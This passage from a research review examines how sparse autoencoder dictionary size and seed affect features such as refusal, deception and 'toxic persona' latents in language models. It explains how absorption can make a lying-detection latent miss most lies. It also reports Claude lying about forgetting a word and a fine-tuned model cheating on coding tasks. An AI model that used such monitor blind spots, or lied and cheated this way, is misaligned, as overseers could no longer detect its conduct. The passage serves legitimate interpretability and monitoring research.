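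Small dictionaries miss features, and large ones contain latents that can be split further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify texts, the best size depended on the dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries tended to do worse.

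This advice works best when dictionary sizes can be tested against known answers. An auditor searching for a hidden goal has no such answers. The auditor could search several dictionaries, but wouldn't know which results to trust if they differed.

### A million, four million and 34 million latents

Leask and colleagues did not study very large dictionaries, but Templeton and colleagues compared three for Claude 3 Sonnet and found both splitting and new features. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents close to the San Francisco latents, where the smallest had nothing similar. They trained only one dictionary of each size, so another seed might have given the smallest an earthquake latent too.

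Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude prompts that each named a concept, took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token, and had a person judge from the latents' explanations whether any was specifically about that concept. Claude could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a dictionary contains a concept depends largely on how common the concept is in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The last column of the table applies this rule.

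| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent if the concept appears about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so its nominal size overstates its coverage. Some of the "dead" latents may just fire rarely. If a latent fires once every 12 million tokens on average, and its firings are independent, it has a 43% chance of not firing at all during the ten-million-token test for dead latents.

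By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest one here. A particular way of deceiving an overseer might be that rare in ordinary text. A smaller dictionary could still represent it through a combination of broader latents, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together can specify New York City. But a search for a single latent with the right label would fail.

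An SAE trained on text with more deception might learn such a latent with a smaller dictionary. That depends on whether deception's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in the language model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two, because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text.

### Absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if each of the narrower latents is easy to find. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, for example, separate latents fire on words that begin with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L", and using both recovers the general concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible change, in which a general latent seems to remain but stops firing on some cases because narrower latents fire on them instead.

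First letters are a useful test case because the right answer is known for every word. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent appeared to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. A linear probe, a simple trained classifier, had learned a direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

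Removing the "short" latent's contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing the latent had little effect when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of its decoder vector. So the model was still using the information about the letter "S", but the latent labelled with that concept no longer carried it.

The incentive is the same as for compounds. The word "short" always starts with S, so using one latent for both the word and its first letter is sparser than using two. In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first latent did not activate whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder became the sum of both features.

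#### A lying latent that misses most lies

Suppose a test set has 100 texts that contain lies, and a general "lying" latent in a small dictionary fires on all of them. In a larger dictionary, narrower latents for denials of fraud, fake reviews and invented alibis fire on 60 of these texts in place of the general latent, which fires only on the other 40. A monitor that relies on the general latent would then catch 40% of the lies instead of all of them.

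The usual checks could easily miss the change. Every text on which the latent fires still contains a lie, so its label remains accurate. Its decoder direction can also stay the same, because absorption affects the general latent's encoder. The two "lying" latents would then have a decoder cosine of 1 and count as a perfect match.

Comparing when they fire would reveal the problem. If both fire with equal strength on the 40 shared texts, and the small dictionary's latent fires equally on all 100, the cosine between their activations is

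$$\rho = \frac{40}{\sqrt{100 \times 40}} \approx 0.63$$

Li's measure of the mismatch between two latents gives 0.6 in this case, above the limit of 0.25. The strict matching rule could also reject the pair. In the simplest case, the encoder has to subtract the direction of each narrower concept as strongly as it adds the general one. If there are three narrower concepts and all four directions are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the old and new encoder vectors would be only 0.5.

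The monitor's errors are harder to notice because the missed lies aren't a random sample. The monitor would miss every denial of fraud and perhaps no other lies, so it could look reliable on a test set without fraud. Monitoring the narrower latents too would help, but someone has to find them first, and their labels may not mention lying, just as the latent that absorbed "starts with S" looked like a latent for the word "short".

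A linear probe for lying may avoid the problem because it reads the activations directly and doesn't depend on which latent fires. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE latent matched a linear probe's overall accuracy at identifying first letters. But probes need labelled examples, which are easy to produce for first letters and much harder to produce for deception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measured rates are underestimates, because they counted only cases in which the main latent did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated. They also warn against relying on latents to track behaviours such as deception. Their evidence comes from spelling, though, and a latent for lying may not miss the same share of cases.

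### When a general latent is cheaper

Sparsity doesn't always favour narrow latents. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, the competition is between a latent for a general concept, such as fruit, and latents for apples, bananas and pears. They model each narrow concept as a shared direction of length 1 plus its own part of length $\alpha$, at right angles to the shared direction and to the other parts. When $k$ narrow concepts are present, $k$ narrow latents reconstruct the activation exactly. A single general latent leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$ but saves $k-1$ active latents. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the general latent is cheaper when

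$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 1$, this limit is 2 when two narrow concepts are present and 1.25 when five are. When only one is present, the general latent saves nothing and loses detail. Different kinds of lies rarely occur on the same token, so in this model a dictionary with enough room would represent the kinds and drop the general concept. (Zhang and colleagues use the word "absorption" when the general latent replaces the narrow ones, which is nearly the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' meaning.)

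This calculation compares the best possible dictionaries of two types, and training may reach neither. TopK SAEs trained on data from this model switched from one type to the other close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. But in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial nested features and found no merged features and no complete recovery of the true ones. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the typical best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. Knowing what the loss favours is therefore not enough to determine what happened to a particular lying latent.

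### Small dictionaries mix features

Using a smaller dictionary to reduce the absorption of general features can introduce a different distortion, called feature hedging. When a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature mixes in part of the other (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

Their simplest SAE had a single latent and two features at right angles. The first feature was present in 25% of activations. The second was present in 5%, always together with the first. Ideally the latent would represent the first feature alone, but that would leave all of the second unreconstructed. If we ignore the SAE's bias and use a decoder direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second, the expected squared error is lowest when

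$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{P(\text{first only})} = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

This gives an angle of about 13 degrees, with the second feature weighted at 0.24 of the first, compared with about a quarter in the trained SAE. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because mixing in the second feature never made the latent fire more often. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes the missing one with a negative weight. A small dictionary's "lying" latent might then respond less to lies in computer code because lies are rarer there than in other text.

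Hedging changes the decoder as well as the encoder, so it affects steering and makes a latent's direction depend on the dictionary size. To measure this in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. To control for the extra training, they also gave it to a copy without the added latents. In a version of the experiment with only one added latent, that latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use.

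In tests on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, every dictionary showed some hedging, but it was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. A researcher who shrinks the dictionary to avoid absorption is therefore likely to get more hedging instead.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries inside the full one. For a set of sizes $\mathcal M$, its main loss is

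$$\mathcal L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \|x - \hat x_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma-2-2B they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If a general latent among the first 2,048 stopped firing whenever a later latent took over, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those activations badly, and the loss would rise.

For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words in a dictionary of 300 latents fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

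On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka design reduced the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents needed per letter from three to one, compared with an otherwise similar SAE. Its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design's scores on almost all tests improved or held steady, while those of other designs often fell.

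Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small SAEs and therefore mix correlated features, an error they call hedging. Hedging adds narrow features to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts them, so the researchers tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three narrow features, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE. But a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

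### Dictionary size in unlearning

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested whether dictionary size affects unlearning, which means making a model worse at chosen material while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. They taught four language models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the latents that responded more strongly to one author than to the others.

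Selectivity is the increase in the model's prediction error on the chosen author divided by the increase on the others. A value of 1 means that the intervention damaged the knowledge it was meant to preserve as much as the knowledge it was meant to remove. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
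| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped greatly in the two larger models but hurt slightly in GPT-2 Small. Leask and colleagues found a similar decline when they tested concept removal on GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity jumped between 8K and 16K latents. A researcher who had tried only the two smallest dictionaries would have concluded that the method doesn't work in that model.

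Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the latents for the chosen author from those for the others. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap, or share of live latents active for both the chosen author and the others, fell from 90% to 80% as the dictionary grew, while in GPT-2 Small it stayed near 96%. Overlap and selectivity are only loosely related, however. In Llama, overlap hardly changed between 16K and 64K latents, but selectivity rose from 4.35 to 6.06.

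Selectivity is also a ratio, so it can be high even when the model forgot little. The facts were new, artificial and confined to a few authors. Knowledge of how to deceive people is probably much more entangled with other knowledge, so the best dictionary size for removing it could be quite different.

### Does the number of features level off?

If splitting eventually stopped, researchers could in principle make a dictionary large enough to settle the question of size. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. They counted "effective features" as

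$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation. If 100 equally active latents each split into two equal halves, $F$ doubles from 100 to 200. If the dictionary gains latents that hardly ever fire, $F$ barely changes.

Bereska and colleagues applied this to a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logical tasks, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. With a coefficient of 0.01, $F$ kept growing across the whole range of sizes, which they attribute to splitting. Suitable regularisation can therefore limit splitting, at least in a tiny network with few things to represent. A stable count doesn't guarantee stable features, though, because two dictionaries with the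 same $F$ could still divide the activations differently.

In Dorrell's limit of very wide dictionaries, splitting continues until every activation has its own latent. When two latents fire together, replacing them with one aligned with their combined output lowers the L1 penalty, as "blue square" did, and this can be repeated. No practical dictionary comes near the size this requires. A stronger penalty also leaves more activations near the SAE's bias with no active latent, so the best solution needs fewer latents. That fits the levelling off in Bereska and colleagues' experiment.

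A larger dictionary might also use its extra latents on common concepts instead of rare ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts whose values form a curve or surface, which an SAE can cover with more and more latents. If each extra latent on a common concept of this kind keeps improving the reconstruction, a growing dictionary may use most of its latents there and never represent the rare concepts. In some artificial examples the improvement stopped early, but the paper leaves open what happens in real models. Templeton and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because their larger dictionaries did represent rarer concepts, roughly in proportion to the number of live latents.

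## Refusal features, the case with an independent yardstick

Researchers can compute a direction for refusal from the language model's activations, without training an SAE, and then check how many latents a given dictionary needs to express it. Retraining the SAE doesn't change this direction, so any change in the result must come from the dictionary. By contrast, if two dictionaries contain different "deception" latents, researchers usually have nothing outside the SAEs to compare them with.

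### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations on the last few tokens before the reply, when the model has read the whole request but not yet begun to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

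Each layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and they selected one by its effect on refusal in a separate set of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same formula with 450 prompts of each kind. In several of the studies below, steering along this direction or along particular refusal latents changed how often the model refused, so the direction and those latents play some part in refusal.

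The refusal direction doesn't depend on an SAE, but it does depend on the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing to help with a crime to refusing questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. At the usual threshold of 0.7, most pairs wouldn't count as the same feature.

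How the direction is calculated matters too. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer questions about facts it doesn't know. The difference of means was 63 degrees from the direction that a trained classifier used to predict these refusals. Kazei attributes this to the difference of means also picking up the topics and dates that distinguished the two sets of questions. Nobody has tested whether this direction coincides with the one for harmful requests, but the same problem could arise there, since harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them. A fair comparison of dictionaries therefore has to use the same prompts, layer and token position for all of them.

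### What "sparse in the dictionary" means

If we average an SAE's reconstructions over each set of prompts and subtract, the bias cancels. This leaves a sum of decoder directions $d_i$, each weighted by the difference in its latent's average activation $\bar f_i$:

$$\hat r = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

The refusal direction is sparse in the dictionary if a few latents are enough to approximate it well. To measure this, researchers take the $k$ latents with the largest differences $\Delta_i$ and choose the weights $c_i$ that bring their sum as close as possible to $r$. The remaining error, as a share of the squared length of $r$, is

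$$E_k = \min_{c}\frac{\big\|r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i d_i\big\|^2}{\|r\|^2} = 1 - \cos^2\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $r$ and its best approximation. A cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of 19%, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%.

Suppose one dictionary has one latent that points exactly along $r$, while another has four mutually orthogonal latents that contribute equally to it. Each of the four has a cosine of only 0.5 with $r$, so a latent-by-latent comparison would find no match, and the refusal feature would seem to have disappeared. Comparing each dictionary with $r$ instead shows that both contain the direction, but the second needs four latents to express it.

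This only works for small $k$, because any $n$ independent latents can exactly reproduce any direction in an $n$-dimensional space. Even $k$ random directions reach a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 0.17 for 64 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

### Web text against chat data

The best-known test of this kind is in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They trained two ReLU SAEs with the same settings on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, which they describe as web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. They put both datasets into the model's chat format.

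The two SAEs performed similarly by ordinary measures. On chat data, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-trained one 75%. Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. But it took more than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained one.

The latents with the largest differences between harmful and harmless prompts also had quite different meanings:

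| Training text | Difference $\Delta_i$ | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | the same, often with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | end of a harmless instruction |
| Web | 1.18 | formatting tokens, often at the end of the model's reply |
| Web | 0.99 | line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | −0.84 | end of a harmless instruction |

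The last row for each SAE has the same description, so one part of the direction may have persisted when the data changed. However, nobody has reported the cosine between those two latents.

Kissane and colleagues also looked for the web-trained latent whose decoder direction was closest to the refusal direction. It seemed to represent "referring to harm", since it often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and not only at the end of a request. They suggest that harmful text is fairly common on the web, but harmful instructions are too rare to get their own latent in an SAE with only 32,768. This fits the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet. If that rule applied here, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. A much larger web-trained dictionary might therefore contain a proper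 refusal latent, but Kissane and colleagues left that test for later work.

This experiment varied the training data and held the dictionary size fixed. It didn't measure variation between seeds because there was only one SAE for each dataset, which Kissane and colleagues list as a limitation. Two further SAEs give some evidence that the difference wasn't due to the seed. One was trained on chat data using activations from the base model (the version before chat training), and the other was trained only on the users' instructions. Both reproduced the refusal direction more faithfully than the web-trained SAE for the chat model. But if the data made no difference, the web-trained SAE would still come last of the four a quarter of the time. The gap of one latent against 32 is harder to attribute to luck, though we don't know how much that number varies between seeds.

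*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024), an earlier study on Phi-3 Mini, is consistent with the idea that training data matters. The researchers trained the SAEs on instruction data, and two latents were enough to approximate a refusal vector usefully. They interpreted both latents as related to refusal, and one seemed to fire more on apologies. Three search methods picked the same pair, but all three searched the same dictionary. The researchers trained eight sets of SAEs on several layers and reported the one that worked best, without showing whether the others contained similar latents. They also doubted that the result was robust.

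Chat data helped less in a harder test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used a linear probe as the yardstick instead of the refusal direction. They trained the probe on Gemma 2 9B IT to recognise harmful intent in a request, whether or not the model refused. On new datasets, where requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single latent from the public Gemma Scope SAEs could fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

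Some of the missing information wasn't in the dictionary. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, it also did worse on the new data than a probe trained on the original activations. Their two main explanations are that the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or that the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. A good linear probe doesn't show which explanation is right. Neither does a refusal direction, because a difference of means exists whether or not the model represents refusal as a single concept.

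Smith and colleagues also retrained SAEs from scratch on chat data and found no significant difference in probing performance between these and the fine-tuned SAEs. This similarity is a kind of persistence, but they didn't report whether the same latents were responsible for it.

### Harm and refusal as separate latents

Contrasting harmful with harmless requests mixes the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues tried to separate the two in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They used public SAEs trained on the base models, one for each layer.

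For each of seven categories of harm, Yeo and colleagues selected 20 latents that were close to the refusal direction and appeared to influence how the reply began. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were on the lists for all seven categories. They interpreted these as refusal latents and the ones specific to certain categories as harm latents. This is a reasonable working definition, but a latent for harm in general would also be on every list and count as a refusal latent. Better evidence for the distinction comes from where the latents fired. Refusal latents were most active on the formatting tokens at the end of the request, while the most influential harm latents fired on relevant words within it.

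Kissane and colleagues' two latents differed in much the same way. The one in their web-trained SAE fired on harmful words, while the one in their chat-trained SAE fired at the end of harmful requests. The web-trained SAE may therefore have captured the recognition of harm but not the step towards refusal. If so, labelling both latents "refusal" would give one name to two different stages of the model's processing.

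The distinction matters for monitoring. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on the refusal latents alone and another on the full activations, using plainly worded requests. They then tested both on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The correct label for these requests was "harmless", since the model had in effect treated them that way. The classifier trained on refusal latents was correct for 85% of them in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for the one trained on full activations. Refusal latents seem to reflect what the model is about to do, so they would be poor at detecting dangerous requests that the model fails to recognise. Smith and colleagues' probe would suit that purpose better, because it still had to classify such requests as harmful.

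### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues searched for latents behind each of their 11 kinds of refusal. They ranked latents by how much more often each one fired on prompts the model had correctly refused than on harmless prompts it had answered. They used one public SAE at each of three layers for Gemma-2-9B-it, and one SAE at one layer for Llama.

A small core of latents, including ones for harmful requests, illegal content and disinformation, ranked highly across the different kinds of refusal. A longer tail of latents appeared for only one or a few kinds, such as short replies like "I don't understand" or legal disclaimers in answers to requests for professional advice. Each of the 11 directions could be a different mixture of the core and part of the tail, which would explain how they can differ so much and still be related.

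The language model that wrote the labels described several core latents in terms of harm with one set of prompts and in terms of things the model can't do with another. The latents and the dictionary were the same both times, so neither retraining nor a change in dictionary size caused the difference. If one SAE has a latent labelled "harmful request" and another has one labelled "unsupported request", we therefore can't conclude from the labels alone that the latents are different.

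Kazei found a similar mixture for unanswerable questions, in one public SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. Several latents corresponded to aspects of style, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology, but there was no single refusal latent. One latent corresponded to the opening word of replies such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". It fired on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, and its cosine with the refusal directions from Kazei's classifiers was at most 0.25. The SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations, and Kazei warns that splitting and absorption could affect which latents were listed. Another dictionary might well divide the style of a refusal differently.

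### Latents that change their role after chat training

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, asked where a chat model's refusal latents come from. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using web-scale training text, and applied it to both the base and the chat model. In each model, they selected the latents that responded most strongly to harmful instructions and used them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction:

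| Number of latents | Cosine, selected in the base model | Cosine, selected in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only five of the 64 latents were on both lists. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training changes when existing features activate, so that some features of the base model come to respond to harmful requests. Using one dictionary for both models was a good choice, because with separate SAEs, part of the difference between the lists could have come from SAE training. However, the base model has no chat format, so they measured its activations on a line break after the instruction instead of on the last formatting token. Some of the difference between the lists may come from this change in position.

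The table also shows that the refusal direction is far from sparse in this dictionary. Even 64 latents leave an error of about 74%, although they do much better than 64 random directions would. Krzyzanowski, one of Kissane's co-authors, had likewise found that the direction was spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope SAE for the same model. Different research groups trained the two SAEs, both on general text. The absence of a compact refusal feature in both is the nearest thing to a replication in this literature.

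Joad and colleagues got a much better approximation for Gemma-2-9B-it. The contributions of their top refusal latents had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding refusal directions. The fitting method can't explain this advantage, because Galichin and colleagues chose the best non-negative weights for their latents, while Joad and colleagues just used the activations. But the studies also differed in the language model, the prompts and how they selected latents, and Joad and colleagues' Gemma SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations. We can't tell which of these differences made the direction easier to express.

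### What persists

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, at two levels of sparsity. They could have used these to test directly whether a refusal latent in the smaller dictionary also appeared in the larger one. Instead they reported one refusal latent for this model and one for Qwen3-4B, which they had identified from a single example of a refused request.

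None of the studies isolates the effect of the seed or the dictionary size on a refusal or harm latent:

| Study | SAEs used for refusal or harm | What the comparison varied |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | one for each training set and model version | training data; base or chat model |
| *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* | best of eight sets | search method |
| Smith and colleagues | original, retrained and fine-tuned | training data and procedure |
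| Yeo and colleagues | one per layer | category of harm |
| Joad and colleagues | three for Gemma, one for Llama | kind of refusal |
| Galichin and colleagues | one | base or chat model |
| He and colleagues | one latent reported per model | language model |
| Kazei | one | way of finding the direction |

Retraining the dictionary leaves the refusal direction unchanged by construction, provided the prompts stay the same. The broad meaning of refusal latents also seems fairly durable, since latents connected with harm or refusal appeared in dictionaries for several models, with different training data and designs. But those latents responded to things as different as mentions of a bomb, the end of a harmful request and the tone of an apology, so saying that a dictionary has a refusal latent doesn't specify what the latent responds to.

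There is no evidence on whether individual refusal latents persist. Seed studies of whole dictionaries give no reason to assume they do, since only 30% of the latents for Llama 3 8B had a strict match in a second seed. Latents that fire often tend to be more repeatable, so refusal latents could be more repeatable than average if the SAE is trained on chat data, where the end of a harmful request is fairly common. By the same reasoning, they should be among the less stable latents in SAEs trained on web data.

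Testing this would require one group of chat-trained SAEs that differ only in seed and another group that differ only in size. Researchers could calculate each SAE's error $E_k$ against the same refusal direction, then check whether the main refusal latents match across SAEs and fire on the same requests.

The two measurements could easily disagree. If $E_k$ stayed the same while the latents changed, every dictionary would contain the refusal direction but split it differently among its latents. A monitor that combined several latents might then keep working after the dictionary was retrained, while one that relied on a single latent might not. If $E_k$ itself varied widely between seeds, finding that one dictionary couldn't express refusal compactly would be weak evidence about the language model.

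## Deception, persona and goal features

Most claims about deception or hidden goals have no equivalent of the refusal direction to be checked against, so researchers judge a latent mainly by the texts that activate it and the effects of steering with it. This evidence can be convincing within one dictionary without showing whether a second dictionary would contain the same latent.

### Secrecy and treachery in Claude 3 Sonnet

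Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, power-seeking and sycophancy. They trained dictionaries of three sizes but showed each of these latents from only one of them. "Secrecy or discreetness" and "sycophantic praise" came from the 1-million-latent dictionary, while "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength" came from the 34-million-latent dictionary. They compared San Francisco latents across dictionary sizes, but did not do the same for deception latents.

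The labels sound more alarming than the texts that activated the latents. The "treacherous turns" latent fired on complaints about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who break their word after a confession. The "biding time" latent fired on a character who stayed silent for nearly ten years and on an army too weak to fight. The labels fit these texts, but none of the texts is about an AI system.

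Steering gave stronger evidence. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't forget a word on request. Just before the answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Raising it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and say that it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Because raising either latent corrected the same lie, a successful steering test doesn't identify which latent was responsible for the lie.

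Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety. They distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. When they asked Claude about itself, features for destructive AI became active, but the researchers pointed out that a model might use such a feature to produce an answer saying that its training had made it harmless. They thought it more important to find out when the features activate than to show that they exist.

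### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

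Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause with one TopK SAE of 2.1 million latents. They had trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and they searched it in stages:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
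3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the largest effect.

The strongest latent was named "toxic persona". In web text it fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it fired on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Many of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm or satire, and their effects differed. The "sarcasm/satire" latent could make the model give false answers, while "toxic persona" led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors.

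This latent could also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for, which made the search easier. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the first stage using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million latents. The researchers didn't find a way to run the steering stages without knowing the behaviour in advance.

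#### Would a second SAE contain the toxic persona?

The same latents stood out in models fine-tuned on different data, and Wang and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning seed, so the result doesn't depend on a single fine-tuning run. However, they used the same SAE throughout, so these comparisons don't test whether the latents persist across SAE seeds or dictionary sizes.

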